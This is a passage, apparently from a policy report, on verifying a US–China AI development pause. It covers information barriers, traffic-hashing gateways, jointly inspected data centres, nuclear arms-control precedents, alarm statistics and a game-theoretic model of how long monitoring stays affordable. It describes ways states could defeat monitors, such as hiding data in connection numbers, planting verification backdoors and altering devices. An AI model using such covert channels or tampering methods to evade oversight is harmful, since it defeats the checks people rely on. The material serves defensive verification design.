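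The verifier must believe a barrier's answer, and the prover must believe that the barrier leaks nothing else. Specialists speak of *authenticating* the equipment for the verifier and *certifying* it for the prover. *Information Protection & Information Barriers*, a collection of documents from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, covers the procedures, devices and software for both. Measures that would satisfy one party often alarm the other. The verifier would like to open the device after a measurement and look at the readings, but the prover needs to keep those readings secret. The prover would like to build the device itself, but could then make it always show a green light.

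Even yes-or-no answers can leak a secret if the verifier chooses the questions. Suppose a device reports whether a training run exceeded a computing limit that the verifier sets. By changing the limit after each answer, the verifier could narrow the true figure to about a millionth of the possible range in 20 questions. The two sides therefore have to agree in advance on which questions the verifier may ask and how often.

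Barriers are also harder to build for AI than for nuclear material. Inspectors can distinguish uranium for power stations from uranium for bombs by how enriched it is. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors at an AI data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted from forbidden computing. An AI barrier often has to process the code, data or weights themselves, which requires far more complicated electronics than a radiation detector does. More complicated devices have more places to hide something.

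### Making a device that both sides accept

The simplest precaution is to use the same design everywhere. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties agree on devices that are as simple as possible, examine the designs together and publish them. A government is less likely to hide a spying function in a device that it must also install at home. Publication also attracts outside testers. One expert told Baker and colleagues that one laboratory does about 90% of its attack testing on open hardware, because open hardware is easier to study and its makers are more willing to fix the flaws found.

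Publishing a device's design doesn't guarantee that the installed device matches it. To check, the verifier can have the prover deliver several supposedly identical devices, then choose at random one to use and others to take home and dismantle. The verifier can't dismantle the one in use, because the prover won't let a device that has handled its secrets leave. The table shows a dishonest prover's chance of getting an altered device into use unnoticed if it alters the optimal number of devices and dismantling reveals every alteration.

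| Devices delivered | Devices dismantled | Prover's best chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 28% |
| 10 | 3 | 13% |
| 20 | 6 | 7% |

If the verifier overlooks half of the alterations, the 13% in the third row rises to about 23%. If the verifier builds the devices instead, the prover can likewise dismantle a random sample to look for hidden transmitters or memory. But random selection can't reveal a flaw in the common design, because every copy has it. It also can't show what happens after installation, so Baker and colleagues add tamper-evident cases and regular inspections of a random sample. Those inspections bring people back into the building. In nuclear arms control, representatives of the host country stay with the inspectors throughout.

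Taking a device apart is much less conclusive when it contains advanced chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent. An attacker could alter the chemical treatment of the silicon or swap one piece of silicon for another inside the package, and nobody can repair such a flaw after installation.

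Duplicate instruments avoid some of this problem, because each side can measure the same thing with its own equipment and doesn't have to believe the other's reading. The host still needs some assurance that the visitor's instrument collects only what they agreed. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, the sensors had a fixed resolution, and the observed country could inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own.

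Cankaya and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. All traffic would pass through a gateway that computes a *hash* of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data and doesn't reveal what the data were. Only the hashes would go to the verifier. A passive optical splitter, made of glass fibre with no processor in it, would give the prover a copy of everything on the verifier's line. The prover could then compute the same hashes and confirm that nothing else was leaving on that line.

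Later, the verifier would pick some of the hashes and ask for the data behind them. The prover would send the data to a secured computing cluster for checking, so the verifier would never see it directly. A false record wouldn't match its hash. If one record in 1,000 were false, 3,200 random checks would give a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much traffic there was.

The gateway also has to stop the prover from smuggling out the results of forbidden work. A computer starts each internet connection with a 32-bit number that its operator can choose largely at will. At 10,000 new connections a second, a country could hide 40 kilobytes a second in those numbers, enough to move a 200-gigabyte model in about two months. The gateway would therefore replace the numbers with ones that the two sides generate together, because a side that chose the replacements alone could predict them or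 hide messages in them. In a typical *coin-flip protocol*, each side commits to a secret number before seeing the other's, and combining the two gives a result that neither controls.

This design controls what leaves the data centre but doesn't directly detect forbidden work inside. It depends on other people watching the building for hidden cables, and it requires the prover to store its traffic for as long as the verifier may ask about it. It also leaves open how to stop messages hidden in what users type. Nobody has yet built the device that Cankaya and colleagues specify. They expect a demonstration to cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus comparatively little for parts, which even a modest joint fund could cover.

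### A data centre that both sides have inspected

The gateway's hashes are useful only if the parties have somewhere to check the data behind them. Baker and colleagues describe a facility with an inner room, where the verifier supplies and runs the computers so that it can trust the results. The prover controls the outer room to prevent leaks. It blocks cables and radio waves, perhaps with a large metal cage, supervises the operators and makes sure that nobody walks out with a storage device. It also limits the facility's communications to an agreed amount of information, and can check their content too if it knows which tests the verifier is running.

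The chips are the difficult part. Scher and Thiergart note that both sides would need confidence that none of the many companies in the supply chain, such as Nvidia, TSMC, Micron or Intel, had introduced a weakness. Open-source processors exist but are far slower than leading AI chips. Scher and Thiergart think the work could take years of collaboration and perhaps require a new building in a neutral country, but that several layers of ordinary security might be enough even if the AI chips are insecure.

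The verifier could use chips from its own suppliers, but the prover's code may not run on them. Imitating the prover's chips in other hardware or software would cost about 10,000 times as much as running the code normally, according to an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed. It would be more practical for the prover to convert its code to run on the verifier's chips. The verifier could also run a small number of the prover's chips and compare the results. Prover chips with a planted weakness would then have to produce nearly the same output as chips without the weakness, which would make cheating much harder.

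### How nuclear rivals tested each other's instruments

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a simpler version of this problem in the 1980s. Their Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited the size of underground nuclear tests, but they couldn't agree on how to measure an explosion. The Americans preferred CORRTEX, which records how fast the shock wave crushes a cable buried near the bomb, while the Soviets preferred to measure seismic waves from a distance. As *Joint Verification Experiment* recounts, the two sides decided to settle the dispute by measuring the same explosions with both sets of instruments.

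They agreed on this at the Washington summit in December 1987. The first test took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, with scientists, technicians and observers from both countries present (Reagan Library, 1988). The second followed on 14 September at the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk. The Americans flew in much of their own equipment, including a 130,000-pound shipment pictured in *JVE at Nevada Test Site*. According to *Lab-to-Lab*, the comparison helped the two governments agree on a verification protocol, and the treaty came into force in 1990, 16 years after they signed it.

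Each team could compare the other's reading with its own, so neither had to trust an unfamiliar instrument. The experiment didn't remove every disagreement. After the second test, the White House said that CORRTEX was effective and "nonintrusive" and that Moscow should now accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988), but this was the judgement of a government that had wanted CORRTEX from the start.

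The design would suit AI well. An American and a Chinese data centre could each train a harmless model while teams from both countries measured the work with their own network taps and power meters. The host could add undeclared computing without telling the visitors when, and the two teams could then compare their findings. Neither country would have to expose a valuable model, and both would learn how often each instrument was wrong.

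In the Trilateral Initiative, Russia, the United States and the IAEA studied between 1996 and 2002 how the agency could inspect plutonium from nuclear weapons, according to *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, a seminar report from VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna. Ordinary measurements could have revealed secrets about how the weapons worked, so from December 1997 experts from all three parties developed a special set of instruments. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* describes them as similar in many ways to the agency's standard equipment, with detectors for gamma rays and neutrons. An information barrier compared the readings with agreed attributes, such as the presence of plutonium, and showed the inspector only whether the item had passed.

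Thomas Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, recalls substantial progress on plans for facilities in both countries. Then both countries elected new leaders, and in Shea's words, the new governments chose to "end the effort, call it a success, and walk away". Scientists continued the work and demonstrated a prototype in 2009, but the IAEA never used such a system to inspect the two countries' weapon plutonium.

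The Joint Verification Experiment took nine months from the summit to the second explosion, whereas the Trilateral instruments took more than eleven years from the start of work to the demonstration. The eleven years aren't a fair measure of engineering time, because the governments abandoned the Trilateral project halfway through. The earlier experiment also had large advantages. It mostly used existing instruments, it didn't need a barrier to hide a weapon's design, and its results were needed for a treaty that had already been signed. A joint AI project would be better off starting with tools that need no barrier, such as chip counts and power meters.

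Shea (2001), in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, also distinguishes between inspecting material that could still reveal weapon secrets and inspecting it after processing has removed them. For AI, the nearest equivalent is to wait until the secrets are out of date. A lab might let a verifier examine a training method after six months, when competitors had found something similar. In Gan's example, though, a six-month delay would use up half of the 12-month response window and double the deterrence threshold to 0.064 findings a month, above the 0.056 that either country would pay for. An agreement would still be possible with a delay of up to about five months.

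Britain and Norway took a different approach. From 2007 they studied how a country without nuclear weapons could check that another had dismantled a warhead without learning how to build one. In a 2009 exercise in Norway they exchanged roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed hosts and Britons the inspectors. A cobalt-60 source stood in for the weapon material, and a jointly developed information barrier showed only whether an item met the agreed description. Exchanging roles is easy and useful, because people design better inspections after they have had to protect a secret themselves. But Britain and Norway are allies, and the exercise contained no real weapon secrets, so it didn't test whether the barrier would survive an attack by a hostile intelligence service. In 2015 the two countries joined the United States and Sweden in a larger group, which held a multilateral exercise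 in 2017, according to Hiroshima for Peace.

### Developing the tools together

Bucknall and colleagues examine four risks of working on AI safety with a rival. The work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or create an opportunity for sabotage. They compare four fields of research on these risks and judge that rivals can work together more easily on verification methods and shared protocols than on common infrastructure or tests of dangerous capabilities.

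Verification does well on the first two risks because it mostly confirms claims about a system instead of discovering something new. For example, a method for proving how much computing a training run used is unlikely to make the next model stronger. One exception is *formal verification*, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification and may reveal properties its developers didn't know about.

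The other two risks are more serious. Engineers may need to know a lot about how a rival's chips work to design a device for them. Bucknall and colleagues note that some proposed devices avoid this by working independently of the particular chip. They also warn of *verification backdoors*, hidden flaws that a country could plant during joint development and later use to appear compliant. They propose developing the tools in the open and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. This should work better for software, which anybody can download and test, than for sealed hardware. It also depends on finders reporting the flaws, and an intelligence agency might value a flaw more than any reward and keep it secret.

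Joint projects can also be slow. Bucknall and colleagues mention ITER, the fusion reactor that several rival powers are building together, which is nine years behind schedule. Joint projects can lose political support too, as the Trilateral Initiative did. But Vaynman's 2026 book argues that uncertainty from changes at home, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible between adversaries, according to the summary in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*.

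The case for accepting these costs is that neither side is likely to trust a tool that the other made alone. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University makes this argument in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026). She writes that Beijing can't separate tests based on American companies' closed models from those companies' interests, while Washington takes little comfort from safety pledges that outsiders can't verify. She argues that the two countries can cooperate without first rebuilding trust. She wants scientists from both, along with colleagues in Europe, Singapore and elsewhere, to build tools that make trust less necessary, and says verification should be "continuous, independent and jointly designed".

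Shih and colleagues divide methods of verifying a claim into those based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. These methods need different amounts of joint work, which matters for a research budget. Two governments can study a mathematical proof separately and reach the same conclusion, but they can't do that with a sealed device in someone else's building.

### Working in parallel or through a third country

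The two countries could also do their research separately. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace) recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would make its own AI safer for its own reasons, whatever the other did. They would share some knowledge of new threats and of how to test for dangerous capabilities, and treat binding agreements as a bonus. If a technique made models 25% safer and only 2% more capable, Sheehan thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it.

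Sheehan's argument is mainly about safety practices and is harder to apply to verification tools. A Chinese safety test that prevents an accident in China benefits Americans even if they know nothing about it, but a Chinese device for proving compliance is useless to them until they trust its results. Talks like those Sheehan describes can show whether the other side understands a risk, but he accepts that they don't guarantee it will act.

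Parallel research has advantages for equipment. Neither side learns the other's methods, one side can continue if the other stops, and two independent designs are less likely to share a flaw. One side can also give designs to the other, as the United States did in the early 1960s when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent an unauthorised nuclear explosion. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because both sides gained from preventing accidents and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. A simple power meter might meet both conditions, but a device that reads the traffic between AI chips probably wouldn't.

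A third country could develop the tools or run the shared data centre. Coe and Vaynman write that a third party solves the whole problem in principle, because it can see everything and report only whether the state is complying. But each rival may suspect the third party of favouring the other, or fear that the other's spies have infiltrated it, as spies reportedly infiltrated the UN inspectors in Iraq. A neutral country would also have to buy its chips from much the same few suppliers. It would be more useful as a host and a maker of simple parts than as the only party that understands the equipment.

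The rivals could combine the three approaches. They could write the specification together, so that both know exactly what the device must and mustn't do. Each could then build its own version and give copies to the other to attack, and a neutral country could host the final trials. A joint fund would pay for the specification, the trials and the rewards for finding flaws, and each government would pay for its own prototype. This would save less money than developing one device together, but it would provide two designs and two sets of attackers.

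### The projects now under way

Most of the published work is still far from this. Besides its pilot recomputation system, Amodo has projects on hashing network traffic, analysing power use and designing taps. It describes its aim as *structured transparency*, in which outsiders can check a few agreed claims while weights, training data, customer data and unrelated details of the site stay hidden.

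Lucid Computing's test site is a set of monitored racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded team attacks the equipment there and has technical authority over the test plan, so Lucid can't steer the team towards easy targets.

All of this comes from Amodo, which gives no detection rates, false alarm rates or costs for either project. Amodo also doesn't say which government funds the attackers or who pays for its pilot, and it mentions no Chinese partner. Even excellent results would therefore leave Beijing with the problem Dong describes, a tool designed and tested without China. Inviting a Chinese team to attack the same racks would be an easy first step, provided the racks held only open models and ordinary chips that China could already examine.

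## Running the monitor, judging its findings and paying for it as conditions change

Even a device that both sides trust will sometimes give a reading that nobody can explain. For example, a power meter may show that the chips in a declared data centre ran for longer than the declared work should have taken. The operator could be hiding a training run, or its software could be slow. Somebody has to find out which it is quickly enough to leave time for a response.

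### From the instrument to a decision

Nuclear inspectors from the IAEA read a device's log on site under the owner's supervision, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same with power meters in data centres. Both sides would see an odd reading at about the same time. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, either government could then raise a concern with the other, and a council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would deal with whatever they couldn't settle.

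| Step | Who acts | Time allowed in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the concern | Inspected country | 36 hours |
| Explain the reading | Inspected country | 5 days |
| Collect documents, hold closed technical sessions | Common technical body | No limit |
| Approve a challenge inspection | Council, by consensus | No limit |
| Open the site | Inspected country | 24 hours |
| Inspect, then decide whether there was a violation | Inspectors, then the council | No limit |

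The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation. Scher and colleagues shorten this to five because AI develops quickly, and they think even that may be too long. A *challenge inspection* is a short-notice visit to a site that a party suspects. Until the inspectors enter, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

The steps with deadlines take about six days in total, but every step that needs the council's agreement is open-ended. Because the council decides by consensus, the accused country can block both the inspection and the ruling. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. In a council of two, the nearest equivalent would be to let an inspection go ahead unless both members object. Baker and colleagues note that nobody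 has ever carried out a challenge inspection under the convention, so its rule is untested.

Reports from employees need different handling. The draft treaty requires the technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities, but it also forbids the body to withhold any information from the US or Chinese government. These rules conflict when the whistleblower works in either country. An agreement would need an exception that lets the body pass on the allegation without naming the whistleblower.

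Baker and colleagues describe escalating responses to worrying but inconclusive evidence. The verifier first asks for an explanation. It can then investigate the suspect site more closely, for example by rechecking more of the site's work or interviewing more of its staff. If doubts remain, the prover could let the devices reveal more than a yes or no, and eventually let the verifier's own people read the prover's code. In an emergency, the verifier could demand that the prover switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. This stops any violation on those clusters, but it is expensive and does nothing about a hidden site.

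Several small violations, each with a plausible excuse, might never produce one clear finding. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to such cases with a partial penalty, or with one that applies only some of the time. They also note that an agreement can make refusal to cooperate a violation. The verifier could then respond to the refusal itself, rather than guess whether the party was hiding something, as American officials did in Iraq.

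### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a monitor makes 1,000 checks, and the inspected country is cheating during 50 of them. If the monitor detects 80% of violations and gives a false alarm in 5% of the checks where the country is complying, it produces 40 true alarms and about 48 false ones. Only about 46% of its alarms are true.

A second check with the same error rates helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's. Both checks would raise an alarm in 32 of the 50 cases of cheating, but in only about two of the 950 cases of compliance. When both raise an alarm, a violation has therefore occurred about 93% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for governments with higher or lower initial suspicion.

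| Chance of cheating before the alarm | After one alarm | After two alarms | If the second check finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 72% | 3% |
| 5% | 46% | 93% | 15% |
| 20% | 80% | 98% | 46% |

The payoffs in Gan's example give a rough test of when an alarm justifies restarting development, though the model has no false alarms. A country that restarts gets 1.0, because a race follows whether or not its suspicion was right. If it waits, it gets 0.6 if the rival is cheating and 2.5 if the rival is complying. Restarting is therefore better only when the chance of cheating is above 79%.

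By this test, a government that began with a 5% suspicion shouldn't restart after one alarm but should after two. A government that began at 20% should restart after the first. The two could therefore disagree over the same reading even if both were reasoning well, so they should agree before the pause begins on what evidence justifies which response. Requiring two alarms lowers the detection rate from 80% to 64%, which is still twice the 32% required for deterrence in Gan's example.

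If the second check doesn't confirm an alarm, the chance of cheating is still 15% (middle row), three times what it was before the alarm. Closer monitoring for a few months would then make sense, and neither side should treat it as an insult.

False alarms also accumulate. With one check a month and a 5% false alarm rate, a complying country has an 84% chance of at least one false alarm during a 36-month pause. If a second check has to confirm each alarm, the chance falls to about 9%. The agreement in Gan's example can survive a chance of up to about 16%, so letting the parties resume development after any single alarm would defeat the purpose of the monitor.

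This depends on the checks making different mistakes. Two power meters on the same supply may both raise a false alarm during an unusual cooling test. If the second check repeats half of the first one's false alarms, two alarms mean a violation only 57% of the time. Interviews with staff would probably be a better second check on a meter than another meter. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work for a wide range of claims. But rewards for whistleblowers may encourage false allegations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when independent evidence confirms the report.

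Some alarms can be resolved by repeating the same test. For example, memory errors in a chip can change the result of an honest computation. Studies that Baker and colleagues cite found up to one such error per billion hours of device operation in one case and up to 30 in another. At those rates, 100,000 chips would produce between 1 and 26 errors a year. Repeating the computation would rule out nearly all of these before they reached diplomats.

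### What treaty commissions could and couldn't do

American and Soviet negotiators expected their inspectors to find things that looked wrong, and they set up standing bodies to discuss them. The INF Treaty of 1987 created a Special Verification Commission, and START, signed in 1991, created a Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission. Either side could call a meeting about a compliance question, and the two sides could also use the meetings to agree on better procedures. Neither commission could outvote a government or order it to do anything.

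Krass, writing in 1985 and quoted by Baker and colleagues, called continuing consultation perhaps the most important form of cooperation in arms control. He thought a consultative commission should be "entirely on the side of preserving agreements". Under START, for example, the United States complained that some of the covers hiding the design of Russian warheads were too large for inspectors to count the warheads properly. The inspectors had to confirm that a missile carried no more warheads than Russia had declared. Several complaints of this kind were still unresolved when the treaty expired in 2009, but neither side had thought them serious enough to withdraw.

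The INF commission failed to resolve a more serious accusation. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violating the treaty too. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the two sides had no recent jointly collected evidence. Washington relied on its own intelligence and didn't publicly identify the missile for several years. The commission met in 2016 and 2017 without settling the matter. In January 2019, Russia displayed the missile's launch canister, but American officials stayed away because they couldn't determine the missile's range from a canister. The United States left the treaty that August.

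More than five years passed between the public accusation and the withdrawal. In Gan's example, the response window is at most 12 months, so an AI agreement couldn't survive a dispute of that length. The two governments had a place to meet but no evidence that both accepted. An AI agreement should therefore keep inspection rights in force for as long as the limit applies.

A government can also stop a commission from working by not attending its meetings. Inspections under New START, the last of the series, stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia postponed a meeting of the treaty's commission planned for November 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty three months later. An agreement could treat a missed meeting like an unanswered request for clarification, as a breach once a deadline passes.

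### The agreement clock

Slow decisions become more dangerous as a pause goes on. A mutual pause freezes the capability of both countries' AI, but both keep installing chips to serve customers and do safety research. A country that starts cheating later therefore has more computing power to cheat with. Gan calls this the *agreement clock*.

Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute. The weaker country's own research would then run twice as fast 12 months into the pause as at the start, and four times as fast after 24 months. If the weaker country cheats on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. Waiting until month 12 to cheat cuts that to 8.6 months, and waiting until month 24 cuts it to 5.7.

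The time doesn't halve each year because the weaker country catches up only partly through its own research. In Gan's calibration, 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. These ideas close about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, regardless of how many chips the country has. Their contribution shrinks as the gap closes, so the last stretch depends on the country's own research. A country six months behind therefore takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

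The deterrence threshold is ξ divided by the response window, so it rises as the window shrinks. At the baseline price of 27, Gan's figures give the following results.

| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Findings needed per month | Cost to each country | Payoff left from complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.0374 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
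| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0 to each country, so by month 24 both would rather race than pay for monitoring. The agreement can no longer be funded from month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.89 months (ξ divided by the participation limit, or 0.383 / 0.0556). Satellites and tests of public models might show no change in the gap between the countries over this period, so the gap is a poor guide to how long a country has to respond.

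Each row of the table shows a separate decision on a different date. Gan doesn't model a series of renewals, so the costs are not instalments and can't be added up.

### What moves the closing date

Changing one input at a time shows how sensitive the date is to each. All the figures below are Gan's except the false-alarm figure, which is calculated from his formulas.

| Change from the baseline | Last month at which the agreement is payable |
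|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both countries do matched safety research | 25.5 |
| Responding to a finding takes one month | 14.8 |
| Responding to a finding takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55% of strategic control after a race | 10.8 |
| False alarms have a 10% chance of ending the pause | About 8 |
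| AI takes 36 months, not 18, to go from automating coding to surpassing scientists | 19.1 |

The baseline assumes that a country can restart as soon as the monitor finds something, but time spent judging an alarm uses up the window just as restarting does. Even the six days of fixed steps in the draft treaty would shorten the payable period by about 25 days, and two months of argument would shorten it by eight months. If the suspected violation is at a declared site, switching off the suspect clusters during the investigation would avoid much of this loss.

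At half the price, the agreement lasts until month 31.8 of a 36-month pause. After that, too little time remains before the planned restart for a cheat to catch up.

If the weaker country does as much safety work as the leader (*matched safety research*), complying becomes more valuable, which reduces the shortest workable window from 6.89 to 5.44 months. There is still a gain after paying to check the safety work, as long as checking adds less than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

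Rivals with similar computing power have less time. Gan gives a formula for a weaker country that does all its own research and is L months behind:

window = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (1 − e^(−γL)) × e^(−γd) / κ]

Here d is the month of the pause, κ is the weaker country's research capacity as a share of the leader's, and γ is the monthly growth rate of that capacity, 0.0578 in the baseline. If the weaker country has equal capacity and is six months behind, its window is 4.4 months at the start and 2.4 months a year later. Both are below the 6.89 months required at the baseline price, so the agreement can't begin. Halving the price lowers the requirement to 3.45 months, which allows the agreement to begin, but by this formula it lasts only about five months.

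Countries in between fare a little better. If the weaker country gets 61% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas instead of 81%, the agreement can be paid for until month 8. At 41%, it can be paid for only until month 2.5. If the countries are also equal in capability, a country that cheats is ahead as soon as it starts, so the result depends on how big a lead would be decisive. If the decisive lead is the progress made in the first 12 months of full-speed development, the agreement lasts until month 12.4. If it is only six months of such progress, no agreement can be paid for.

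Gan finds that the date depends most on how fast compute grows and how much monitoring costs. Gan's cost figure is invented, and the growth rate may be too high. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that the dollar value of OpenAI's compute stock has been growing about 2.2 times a year, or doubling roughly every ten and a half months. It also projects that growth will slow as projects get larger and take longer to build. Computing power grows faster than its dollar value when newer chips do more work per dollar, so the true rate could be closer to Gan's. If compute doubled every ten and a half months, two equal countries with a decisive lead of 12 months could keep their agreement until about month 20, not month 12.4.

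The closing date also depends on the leader's response window, which Gan fixes at 12 months throughout, although growing compute would also help a leader that cheated. If the window instead shrinks from 12 months at the same rate as it does between equals, the closing date moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

The agreement can start and stop working at quite different times depending on how much danger is assumed. With the risks in Gan's simulated scenario, it works only from month 6.1, when the threat to restart becomes believable, until month 10.4. In the milder version of the scenario, the parties can pay for it only until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

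The agreement can last longer if a temporary lead matters less than Gan assumes, but it would end sooner if disaster could happen before the end of the game or if governments discounted the future. A treaty should not specify month 18.9, but negotiators should expect monitoring that is enough on the first day to be too little a year later.

### A budget that rises

If the fund's budget is flat and monitoring stays at 0.0319 findings a month, the chance of detecting a secret advance in time starts falling immediately, from 32% to 24% by month 12 and 20% by month 18. Keeping it at 32% requires 17% more monitoring in the first six months, 19% more in the next six and 21% more in the six after that.

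Baker and colleagues think that, for most methods, checking several times as fast costs roughly that many times as much. The budget would therefore have to rise about as quickly as the speed of monitoring, unless research makes the tools cheaper. If the two governments can't agree on a new budget, the next scheduled increase should take effect automatically, because keeping last year's budget would let either country weaken the monitor by refusing to negotiate.

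The schedule should follow the number of installed chips as well as the calendar. Inspectors count the chips anyway, so contributions can rise if the number grows faster than expected. The parties could also limit that growth. According to Baker and colleagues, a verifier that checks only a cap on computing power needs to know that there are no undeclared clusters, but not what the chips are doing. If installed compute stopped growing, waiting would no longer make a secret programme faster, and the window in Gan's model would stop shrinking. But the cap would also limit services to customers, and it depends on finding hidden data centres.

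### Review dates and a shorter pause

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues schedules its first review conference after three years, though they say the interval may need to be shorter. In Gan's baseline, the agreement would have stopped being payable about 17 months before that conference. Reviews every six months would suit that timeline better.

Each review should reset the deadline for finding and answering a secret advance. Suppose the parties set a deadline of one year, which suits the start of the pause. If the weaker country begins cheating in month 12, it catches up in 8.6 months, so a finding after ten months would meet the deadline but come too late. By month 12, the deadline should be well under 8.6 months, and it should include the time needed to judge the evidence and restart development.

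If a review shows that the required monitoring will soon cost too much, the parties can look for cheaper tools, shorten the procedure, add safety research or end the pause earlier. At month 18.9, a cheat needs 6.89 months to catch up, so it won't have time if both countries are due to restart by about month 25. By this arithmetic, a 25-month pause could stay within the limits of Gan's example throughout, but a 36-month pause couldn't. Plan A's pause lasts five years, so it would need much cheaper monitoring or slower growth in compute. A shorter pause also leaves less time for safety research, and a country might still cheat near the end to gain ground before the restart.

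### Reserves that outlast a missed payment

If the monthly bill is proportional to the number of findings needed, a reserve that covers one response window at the start of a pause will still cover one later, because the bill rises as the window shrinks and the two changes cancel out. The reserve must cover 12 months at 0.0319 a month at the start and 7.1 months at 0.0539 a month in month 18, a total of 0.383 in both cases.

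The reserve also has to cover the time between a missed payment and a declared default. If that takes two months, covering them costs 69% more in month 18 than at the start. The rules should let the inspectors draw on the reserve without a new vote.

### Rules for leaving

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice of withdrawal, the INF Treaty required six months, and the Outer Space Treaty requires a year, as would the draft AI treaty. A country that announces its withdrawal gives its rival a warning that the rival would not get if the country advanced in secret, so the most important rule is that inspections continue until the notice period ends.

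When the United States gave six months' notice in February 2019 that it was leaving the INF Treaty, it suspended its obligations at the same time, and Russia followed, so the notice period did little to keep either country complying. An AI agreement could make each country pay its monitoring bill for the notice period in advance and forfeit the money if it blocks inspectors before the period ends, and the forfeited money should go towards monitoring. A deposit can't force a government to admit inspectors, but shutting them out during the notice period would itself be a clear finding, and the other country could restart at once.

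The draft treaty goes much further, requiring a departing state to hand over its large AI clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. If that state later worked towards superintelligence, the other parties could respond with measures ranging from sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions didn't stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States or China would be far harder to coerce, and neither is likely to agree in advance to give up its chips.

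They also mention ways to make leaving physically difficult. Each country could hold a switch that permanently disables the other's clusters, or chips could need regular approval from both countries to keep working. The countries could also put the most important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if a party withdrew. These measures would deter a sudden exit better than a deposit would. But each government would have to trust its rival not to use the switch, or withhold an approval, in a crisis that had nothing to do with AI.
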